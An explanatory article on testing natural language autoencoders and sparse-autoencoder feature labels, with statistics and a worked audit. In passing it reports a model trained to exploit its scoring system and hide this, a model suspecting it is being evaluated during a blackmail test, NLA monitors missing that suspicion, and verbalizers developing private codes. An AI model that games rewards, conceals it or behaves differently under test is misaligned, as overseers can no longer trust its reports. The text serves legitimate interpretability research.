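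This objective doesn't require readable English. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read pieces of text and described what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. A penalty in later training kept the verbalizer close to this style. The verbalizer thus learned how to phrase role claims from guesses that Opus made without seeing any internal states.

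The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average internal state. A reconstructor that always produced h̄ would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If the average squared distance from h̄ is 0.50 and the average reconstruction error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, while training on Opus's summaries alone typically gives 0.3 to 0.4. An FVE of 0.7 means that the rebuilt states capture 70 percent of the variation among the real ones, not that 70 percent of the claims are true.

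### Identifying a state without describing its role

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the score rewards a text for picking out the right state, whether or not it correctly describes what the state does. They imagine an explanation with two clauses. The first says that the state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first clause already gives the reconstructor everything it needs, the second can be true, missing or false without affecting the score:

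| Second clause | Rebuilding error | What should happen if we remove the state |
|---|---|---|
| The model is deciding to soften bad news | Same | The bad news becomes blunter |
| None | Same | No prediction |
| The model is estimating the reader's social class | Same | The model makes different assumptions about the reader |

The clause about social class is a substantial claim, but the score doesn't depend on whether it is true. This problem differs from that of the dormitive virtue, an explanation that has too little content.

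Šekrst and Geld present equal scores as a limiting case. They accept that a role clause can also change the rebuilt state, but say the score then reflects that change rather than whether the clause is true. For example, a reconstructor that responds mainly to "rabbit" would rebuild nearly the same state from "planning to write 'rabbit'" and "remembering the word 'rabbit'". One that had learned how planning a word differs from remembering it would do better with the true clause. The argument therefore shows that a high score is not enough to establish a role claim, but we need experiments to find out how often such claims are false.

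### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it would normally complete with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's text for the line break already mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that Opus was planning the rhyme. To test this, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the text. They rebuilt a state from each version and added the difference to the real state:

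Δ = ĥ(edited text) − ĥ(original text)

new state = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. When α was 0.5 or higher, no lines ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

This is causal evidence that something at the line break influences the rhyme. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the edited text contained both "mouse" and "house", so the change might have promoted those words without altering any plan. The formula also scales every Δ to the same length relative to h, so an edit that hardly affects the reconstruction still produces a strong push, possibly in a direction that is mostly noise. A tester should report the length of Δ before rescaling.

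In a second experiment, the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the NLA's text so that even numbers would bring a penalty instead. The resulting change made odd answers more common than a random change did. This result is more convincing because the edit didn't supply the answer. But Opus's behaviour on this prompt was fragile, and the experiment did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public API.

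Šekrst and Geld accept that the state is causally connected to the choice, but not that it must be a belief about rewards. It could also represent the task instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs. The steering may also have worked like an extra instruction to Opus that even numbers were bad. A better control than a random vector would be an edit about an irrelevant penalty, such as one for long answers. If that produced as many odd numbers, the claim about even numbers would not explain the effect.

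### Removing and falsifying single claims

If the reconstructor relies on claims being true, removing a true claim should increase the reconstruction error more than removing a false one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims about the input from NLA texts and check them against the input. Removing true claims increased the error more on average, and removing false but related claims increased it more than removing unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims.

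Šekrst and Geld take the difference between related and unrelated false claims as evidence that the score rewards closeness. They also note that the experiment included no claims about the model's own processing and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation, which is that removing a false claim can also remove correct information. In one case, the input was about Korean historical records, and the NLA's explanation included a source that the input didn't mention, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Removing this claim also removes the correct information that the text concerns Korean history. To test whether the reconstructor depends on the false detail, we should replace the title with that of another Korean source and keep the rest.

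Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, did this kind of test on a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model. He changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction worsened. The score was a normalized cosine similarity:

score = (similarity to the correct state − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

The chance level is the average similarity to states from other texts. The original explanations scored 0.84, but only 2.1 percent of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. Paraphrasing the text had little effect on the reconstruction, but hiding its content words made it fail. The score therefore depended much more on the general topic than on the details.

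The 2.1 percent is a lower bound. In a control where a topic was known to be present, a related test detected it only 28 percent of the time. If the test were equally insensitive to specific claims, the true share would be about 2.1/0.28 = 7.5 percent, which is still small. Dingeto attributes the result mainly to missing information, since simple classifiers trained on the internal states also recovered specific facts much less accurately than the topic.

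A large drop in the score doesn't prove a claim is true either. Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace descriptions whose contents he knew exactly. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. For example, a pair could use "red" for a high price, so changing "red" would damage the reconstruction even though nothing in the text was red.

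Dingeto exposed the codes with a second reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer. Where codes were present, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 0.53–0.89 with the original reconstructor to 0.08–0.23 with the second. The second reconstructor's output still depended on true claims.

The released NLAs show little sign of such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their passages or translating them into French caused only small drops in FVE. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had an uninvolved model rewrite explanations from another released NLA. The rewriting moved the rebuilt state only 2.1 percent as far as switching to an explanation of a different state did.

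Denamganaï also used the NLA's reconstructor to pick which of two texts better matched an internal state. It picked the correct text in all 320 comparisons when the wrong text came from another conversation, but only 60.2 percent of the time when the wrong text was a copy of the original with one claim falsified. The second result is based on 35 comparisons and has a standard error of 6.7 points, which puts it about 1.5 standard errors above chance.

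Denamganaï treated the NLA's original text as the true one, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would lower the result. But the two tasks still differ greatly, and the easier one resembles what the training objective requires.

### What other methods confirmed

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLA texts to form hypotheses and then checking them by other means. In one case, they asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA texts suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on it. An attribution graph, which traces how features contribute to an output, supported this by showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

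In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA texts mentioned the language long before the model used it, suggesting that the model represented the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

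Both cases show that NLA texts can help researchers find real causes. They are selected examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often a role claim is wrong. In each case, the support for the causal explanation also came from the second method. Šekrst and Geld argue that such checks are least available for the tasks where people most want to use NLAs, such as detecting hidden goals.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect that suspicion. NLA texts mentioned evaluation more often on tests than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Steering the model towards or away from awareness of evaluation also had the expected effects.

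Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. We can separate these explanations with prompts that look like a benchmark but give the model good reason to think the user is real, such as a student pasting in an exam question for help with homework. In the original data, the researchers' grader wrongly marked two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts as showing awareness of evaluation because they were conversations about designing evaluations.

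### Could someone write the same text from the input alone?

An NLA text may be correct about the input and still reveal nothing that a good reader couldn't infer from the input itself. *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (ICML 2026) used datasets from earlier work to test several methods that turn a model's internal states into text. It found that such methods can succeed on these benchmarks without any access to the target model's internals, so success on such a benchmark is not evidence that a method has read the model's state.

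Controlled experiments in the same paper showed that the texts often reflect information stored in the verbalizer rather than in the target model. Suppose the target processes a sentence about Bhutan but has no information about the country's capital. A verbalizer that detects Bhutan in the target's internal state might add "Thimphu" from its own training, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the target had that information too.

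Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report one of the most impressive results for NLAs. They studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An automated investigator with an NLA could discover this without seeing the training data. But the NLA's verbalizer began as a copy of the model being investigated, so the information may have come from the verbalizer's own weights rather than the internal states it was given. We could check by giving this verbalizer internal states from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. If it still wrote about exploiting the scoring system, the information would not have come from those states.

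Other evidence suggests that the explanations sometimes contain information that the model doesn't report from the input. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) asked Qwen3-8B about hidden attributes of texts, such as the native language of people who wrote essays in English. The model received either the text or NLA explanations of four to eight of its internal states from reading the text. It was more accurate with the explanations for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. This is a much better control than an arbitrary baseline, because the same model answers from both sources. However, a stronger reader might be able to get the answer from the essay, or the trained verbalizer may have made inferences that the target model hadn't made.

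Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether a model explains itself better than other models explain it, which they call privileged access. They trained several models to describe SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B. The explainer received a feature's direction but no text on which it fired. They also tested the explainers on full internal states, a kind of input they hadn't trained on. These are average simulation scores:

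| Explainer | New SAE features | Full internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target model | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without alignment | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with alignment | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Copy the label of the most similar training feature | 0.34 | 0.39 |

The explainers beat the copying method on new features, so they learned more than a list of known labels. Since they were not given the input, they must have got useful information from the direction itself.

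"Privileged access" may be a misleading name for much of the advantage, though. Llama-3-8B did about as well as the target, and the 70B model improved greatly when Li and colleagues first trained it to convert the target's states into its own format. The target's main advantage may be that it doesn't need this conversion.

These results are consistent with the ICML paper, which shows that a verbalizer can pass some tests without internal information. Li and colleagues show that a model can extract such information when it has nothing else to work from. Their simulation scores support only input claims, but they also trained explainers to predict the results of interventions, such as what the model would write after "Paris is the capital of" if some of its internal states came from a sentence about Rome. The target model again had an advantage. This training rewards correct claims about what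 a state does.

A small 2026 experiment used NLA explanations of each feature's five strongest examples to write ordinary labels for 40 SAE features from Gemma-3-27B, then tested the labels on the next ten examples. Detection and fuzzing scores were close to chance, but so were the scores of labels written directly from the same five examples.

For one feature, the direct label mentioned the shopping site Redbubble and the NLA-based label mentioned e-commerce listings. Weaker examples included a software bug fix and an article about an Indian bandit, which fit neither label. Since the standard method failed too, we can't tell from this experiment whether NLA texts are a worse source of labels. They do have an obvious disadvantage, because each text describes a whole internal state and the feature contributes only part of that state.

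### A procedure for one explanation

Suppose a model has read "The teachers near the door", and an NLA's description of the model's state at "door" makes three claims: the text is about a school, the subject is plural, and the model is using this to prepare a plural verb. The first two claims are about the input, and the third is about the state's role. We can test them in four steps.

1. **Split the text into single claims and check those about the input.** "The subject is plural" is correct. "The text is about a school" is plausible but not certain, so we should count it as borderline. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general claims, and claims that recur at several tokens, are more often true. Recurrence is limited evidence, however, since neighbouring states come from nearly the same text and the verbalizer can repeat a mistake.

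2. **Write a control explanation from the input alone.** Give the text, but not the internal state, to another copy of the model and ask for an explanation in the same style. It will probably also mention a plural verb, because anyone who knows English would expect one. The NLA's role claim then has no support beyond what we could have guessed. We should also give the verbalizer a state from an unrelated text, to find out which claims it makes about almost anything.

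3. **Delete one claim, then falsify it instead.** Change "plural" to "singular" and leave everything else alone. Suppose the rebuilding error rises from 0.150 to 0.156, while paraphrases with the same meaning give errors between 0.147 and 0.158. The change is within the normal variation, so we have no evidence that the reconstruction depends on this claim. If the error rises clearly, we should repeat the test with a separately trained reconstructor to rule out a private code.

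4. **Intervene on the model.** The role claim predicts that making the state singular will raise the probability of "is" relative to "are". We can build the change from the edited explanation, but we should also replace the state at "door" with the one from "The teacher near the door". This second intervention doesn't rely on the reconstructor. It still works if step 3 found no effect because the reconstructor ignores grammatical number.

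If the edited explanation changes the verb but the replacement doesn't, the model can respond to a singular signal at "door" but probably doesn't get the subject's number from there in this sentence. It may take the number directly from "teachers" when it predicts the verb. The NLA's role claim would then be wrong, even though its claim about the plural subject is right and the steering worked.

### Use in monitoring

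Anthropic publicly announced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld object that readers of such announcements may treat an NLA text as testimony about what a model thinks, or the absence of a worrying text as proof of innocence.

Anthropic's more recent description of its practice, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), is more cautious. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal states into text, but its interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has also moved away from trying to understand networks completely and towards safety work that could help within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so researchers can't rely as much on reading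 what the models write.

A monitor can be useful even if many of its claims are false, because it only has to flag which transcripts to investigate. The absence of an alarm is much harder to trust. An NLA generates about 500 tokens per internal state, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled only 50 tokens from each response when they looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, this method found suspicion less often than it appeared in the model's written reasoning. The NLA explanations didn't mention the suspicion even at tokens right next to where the model wrote it.

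## Decide how much to test and what to record

A label needs little testing if its readers will look at the feature's examples before relying on it. It needs much more if they will use it instead of the examples, or to claim that a model relies on a concept.

### When an untested label is enough

Suppose a researcher wants to study how a model handles citations and searches a database of labels for "citation". The search returns ten features, only three of them correctly labeled, and the researcher wastes perhaps ten minutes on the other seven. Testing every label in an SAE with 16,384 features would take far longer, so a plain summary of the strongest excerpts is good enough for this purpose.

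Quick labels are also a reasonable way to begin an inquiry, since even a label that only restates the activation pattern can suggest where to look. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should treat interpretability claims as statistical inferences, with controls and stated uncertainty. But it exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

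This defence fails once people stop checking the examples. If a paper reports that 4 percent of a model's features concern citations, the figure depends on thousands of labels that nobody has checked. An unsuccessful search is also weak evidence that a feature doesn't exist. A citation feature labelled "four-digit years" won't come up in a search for "citation".

### Match the evidence to the claim

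The October 2026 survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* grades the evidence for four kinds of claim about a feature. In shortened form:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description is right | Selected firing examples | Correct predictions on new firing and silent examples | Near misses, counterexamples and similar features |
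| The feature predicts an outcome | Correlation in the training data | Accuracy on new data, against a baseline | Other kinds of data, and checks for leaks and confounders |
| The model uses the feature in a certain way | Poorly controlled changes in behaviour | A targeted intervention with the predicted effect | Tests of other pathways and of errors the SAE introduces |
| Changing the feature controls behaviour | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with side effects measured | Equally well-tuned alternatives, robustness and persistence |

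A company that wants to flag passages containing citations makes a claim of the second kind. It needs to know how often the feature is right on new passages, and the wording of the label hardly matters. For a known target like this, the survey recommends starting with an ordinary classifier trained on the model's internal states. An SAE is more attractive when researchers don't yet know what to look for, or want to reuse features for many questions.

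The survey also advises choosing tests to suit the claim instead of using a fixed checklist. Finding that a change to a feature affects unrelated outputs counts against the claim that the feature's effect is specific, but not against the claim that it has the effect. We therefore have to write down the claim before choosing tests. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* similarly asks researchers to specify the quantity they want to estimate, so that they can tell whether their method measures it.

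### An audit of "four-digit years"

Suppose a feature fires only on years inside citations, such as "Moreau (1987)". An explainer read the 20 excerpts that activate it most strongly and labeled it "four-digit years", which is true of all of them. A researcher who wants to claim that the model uses this feature to keep track of years needs to test both an input claim and a role claim.

When the excerpts come from other documents, the judge accepts all 100 firing ones and rejects 96 of 100 random silent ones, so the label's balanced accuracy is 0.98. The judge wrongly accepts the other four, which are the only silent excerpts that contain a year.

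The result is very different on text written from the label. Someone who hasn't seen the activations writes 40 sentences containing a year, such as "The bridge opened in 1932". The feature fires on only three of them, all of which cite a publication. The label's precision on these sentences is therefore 7.5 percent, although its recall on the held-out text is 100 percent because all 100 firings there were on years.

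The usual near misses don't reveal that a label is too broad, because such a label's mistakes are on texts that fit it. The feature stays at zero on "PIN 4471", "1,987 sheep" and 18 similar texts, as the label predicts. Small changes to a matching text are more informative. The feature fires on "Moreau (1987) disagreed" but not on "Moreau disagreed in 1987" or "The mayor (1987–1991) disagreed", so neither the year nor the brackets are enough to activate it.

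The label also beats the standard controls. It scores 0.98 on the held-out excerpts, compared with 0.51 for shuffled labels, 0.54 for the best rule that ignores the label, and 0.78 for a list of the years in the source excerpts. But the narrower label "years in citations" scores 1.00, so the original label's score is not evidence that it has the right scope.

A neighbouring feature fires on the dates of historical events. The tester collects 32 pairs of texts. In each pair, one text activates only the citation feature and the other activates only its neighbour. Given the label "four-digit years", the judge rates both texts as equally likely every time, so the score is 0.5, the same as guessing.

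Finally, the tester checks the role claim on 100 prompts such as "Moreau (1987) measured the river. The study came out in". The model gives the correct year an average probability of 0.84. Setting the feature to zero at the citation lowers this to 0.83, and equally large changes to random active features have the same effect. These results don't support the claim that the model uses this feature to keep track of years.

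### Is the label wrong, or the feature?

A label can fail because its author missed the pattern, or because the feature has no single pattern. We should rewrite the label in the first case, but rewriting won't help if the feature has no single pattern. Kim and colleagues built the DECODE system to help researchers tell these cases apart, and tried it on 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9b.

DECODE first compares features with similar directions, because some faults are visible only when two features are viewed together. For example, one feature fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which activates a different feature. Each feature could have an accurate label even though the boundary between them is arbitrary.

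The user then reads 20 examples where a feature fires, looks for a pattern, and compares it with labels from three explainers. If the examples share a word form that the labels omit, the fault is "Missed Syntax". If they share a topic or tone that the labels omit, it is "Missed Context". If they share nothing, it is "Noisy Activation", and the remedy is to retrain the SAE or leave the feature out.

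Three experts each labeled a small sample by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest. They classed 45 to 51 percent of the features as well explained and 43 to 46 percent as noisy, so they attributed most failures to the features. A rule that used only scores identified just 10 percent of the noisy features and classed 58 percent of them as well explained.

These comparisons rely on a reference set of 233 features, which one of the researchers labeled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Even the three experts' combined judgments averaged an F1 of only 0.62 across the categories, so the comparisons are more useful for finding the most common kind of fault than for diagnosing a particular feature.

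A verdict of "noisy" should also be provisional, because the reader may have missed a pattern. One expert rejected the label "missing" for a feature, then noticed that the feature fired on paraphrases such as "citation omitted". A feature with two clear triggers could also look noisy to someone searching for one. Kim and colleagues suggest that features with two triggers may need their own category.

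Explainers can do some of this sorting. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tells its explainer to answer "Unlabelable" when the sentences have nothing in common. *BehaviorBox* (2025) has Claude 3.5 Sonnet propose a label, then recheck it against the examples and keep it, replace it or reject the feature. The researchers rewrote labels they could correct and discarded features whose examples didn't fit together. Both procedures save work, but neither would have helped with "four-digit years", because that label fits all its examples.

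In our audit, the firings clearly have something in common, so the problem is the label. The tester changes it to "publication years in citations".

### Retest the corrected label

The texts in the first audit may have influenced the new label, so the tester needs different ones. The tester also has to decide in advance what counts as a citation. Here the tester counts references to books, papers and court cases, but not years after film titles.

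Someone writes 20 new sentences containing citations, and the feature fires on 16 of them. The estimated precision is 80 percent, but with so few texts the true value could be quite different. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of texts, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. For 16 of 20, this is

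(0.8 + 0.096 ± 0.200) / 1.192 = 0.58 to 0.92

The label might be wrong about four texts in ten or fewer than one in ten. The tester therefore has 180 more sentences written, and the label is now correct on 160 of 200. The share is still 80 percent, but the interval is now 74 to 85 percent. Ten times as many texts make the interval about a third as wide. The decision to add texts should depend on the interval's width, not on whether the first result was disappointing.

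For planning, a simpler formula is accurate enough:

n ≈ 3.84 × p(1 − p) / h²

where h is the acceptable error in either direction. If we expect a precision of about 80 percent, we need roughly 61 texts to estimate it within 10 percentage points and 246 to estimate it within 5.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) explain in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* why the more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n], is a poor choice for small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, its "95 percent" intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. It also gives a perfect score an interval of zero width, whereas the Wilson interval for 20 correct out of 20 is 84 to 100 percent.

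Real checks can use very few texts. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do SAE research, compares the features agents choose with reference features. It took some reference features from public presets and checked the others on eight matching texts, eight near misses and four neutral texts. Even if a feature fired on all eight matching texts, its true rate of firing on such texts could be as low as 68 percent.

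These intervals also assume the texts are independent. If the 200 sentences were ten close variations on each of 20 originals, and all ten variations on an original always gave the same result, they would contain no more information than 20 sentences. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods for grouped examples like these and for F1, which isn't a simple average over texts.

The tester also collects 200 new natural firings, all on years in citations. Recall is therefore 100 percent, with an interval of 98 to 100 percent. The feature stays at zero on 100 new near misses, including "*Amadeus* (1984)". Half of the near misses use years from the original source excerpts, so a label that only listed those years would have failed. With new pairs of texts, the judge distinguishes the feature from its neighbour in 31 of 32 cases.

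The feature didn't fire on 40 of the citations, including all 29 court cases. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking for gaps like this, because a more specialised feature may have taken over some of the cases. If we excluded court cases, precision would rise to 160 out of 171, or 94 percent. But that exclusion is based on the test results, so the tester records the narrower label as a hypothesis, which would need testing on another set of unused texts.

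In the first intervention, setting the feature to zero also seemed to make verbs such as "found" and "argued" less likely after the closing bracket, which suggested a new role claim. The tester lists ten such verbs, predicts that their total probability will fall by at least 0.10, and tests this on 100 new prompts that end with a citation. The probability falls from 0.46 to 0.29, but only to 0.45 after equally large changes to random active features. By the survey's standards, this is only moderate evidence for the role claim, because nobody has tested other pathways.

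### Testing thousands of features

Suppose we test labels for 16,384 features on 20 texts each, and every label has an 80 percent chance of being right on each text. The probability that a label gets all 20 right is 0.8²⁰, or 0.0115, so about 189 labels will have perfect scores. On 20 new texts, those labels would average 16 right. In practice some labels are better than others, but the highest-scoring ones will still include many that were lucky.

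The remedy is to retest the highest-scoring labels on new texts and report only the second result. Retesting the top 100 labels on 200 texts each takes 20,000 judgments, about 6 percent of the 327,680 needed for the first round.

The usual statistical correction for multiple tests limits the risk of even one false alarm, which is a different problem. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested so many locations without this correction. To keep the risk of any false alarm below 5 percent across 16,384 labels, we would divide 0.05 by 16,384. With 20 texts per label and a judge who is right half the time by guessing, only a perfect score would pass. This would exclude useless labels,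 but all 189 lucky ones would still pass.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) instead limits the expected share of false discoveries. It compares real features with synthetic ones, called knockoffs, which have similar statistics but no independent connection to the task. About 25 percent of the highly active features in one layer proved relevant to the task, and the paper attributes the other 75 percent to noise or spurious correlation. A feature for citations may have nothing to do with a particular task and still be labeled correctly, so this result doesn't mean that 75 percent of labels are wrong.

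The ranking can change with the text collection as well as with the random draw. When van der Ben and colleagues compared simulation scores from two general collections of web text, the two top-ten lists of features overlapped less than expected by chance. They recommend trusting a ranking only if, over repeated runs, stable differences between features account for at least half the variation in scores and the top features overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance.

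### What to record

Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but their methods made direct comparison of the results impossible. Lan and colleagues recommend tracing every claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it, and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

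The record should list the input claim and the role claim separately. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.7 labeled one feature from two kinds of text. It wrote labels about a topic when given the natural excerpts with the strongest activation. When given text written while the feature was strongly amplified, it described a structural property that applied across topics. It used exactly the same words for that property on two runs, which shows that the labeling was consistent but not that the description was correct. A record with a single field for "meaning" would have hidden the difference between the topic labels and the structural description.

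The record should also let someone else repeat the test. Van der Ben and colleagues ask for the text collection, the number of firing examples and how the researchers selected them, the number of random draws, the explainer, and a measure of stability. Chen adds the score of the best rule that ignores the label. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks which alternative explanations remain open. For the invented feature, the record could look like this:

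| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Feature and text | Feature 4,071, layer 12; fires above zero; English web pages and scientific papers, split by document |
| Examples seen | The 20 strongest excerpts, from which Llama 3.1 70B wrote "four-digit years"; all texts and prompts from the first audit, which led to the correction |
| Controls in the first audit | Original label 0.98; best rule that ignores the label 0.54; list of years 0.78; one draw, so stability unknown |
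| Tested input claim | "Publication years in citations", including court cases. Precision on written text: 160 of 200 (80%, interval 74–85%). Recall on natural firings: 200 of 200 (100%, interval 98–100%). Near misses: silent on 100 of 100. Neighbour: 31 of 32 pairs correct |
| Tested role claim | Raises the probability of ten reporting verbs after a citation. Setting the feature to zero: 0.46 to 0.29. Random active features: 0.46 to 0.45. 100 new prompts |
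| Claim without support | The model uses the feature to keep track of years |
| Untested hypotheses | The feature responds only to scholarly citations. Another feature responds to court cases. Adding the feature where there is no citation makes reporting verbs more likely. The label's precision is higher on ordinary text, where court cases are rarer |
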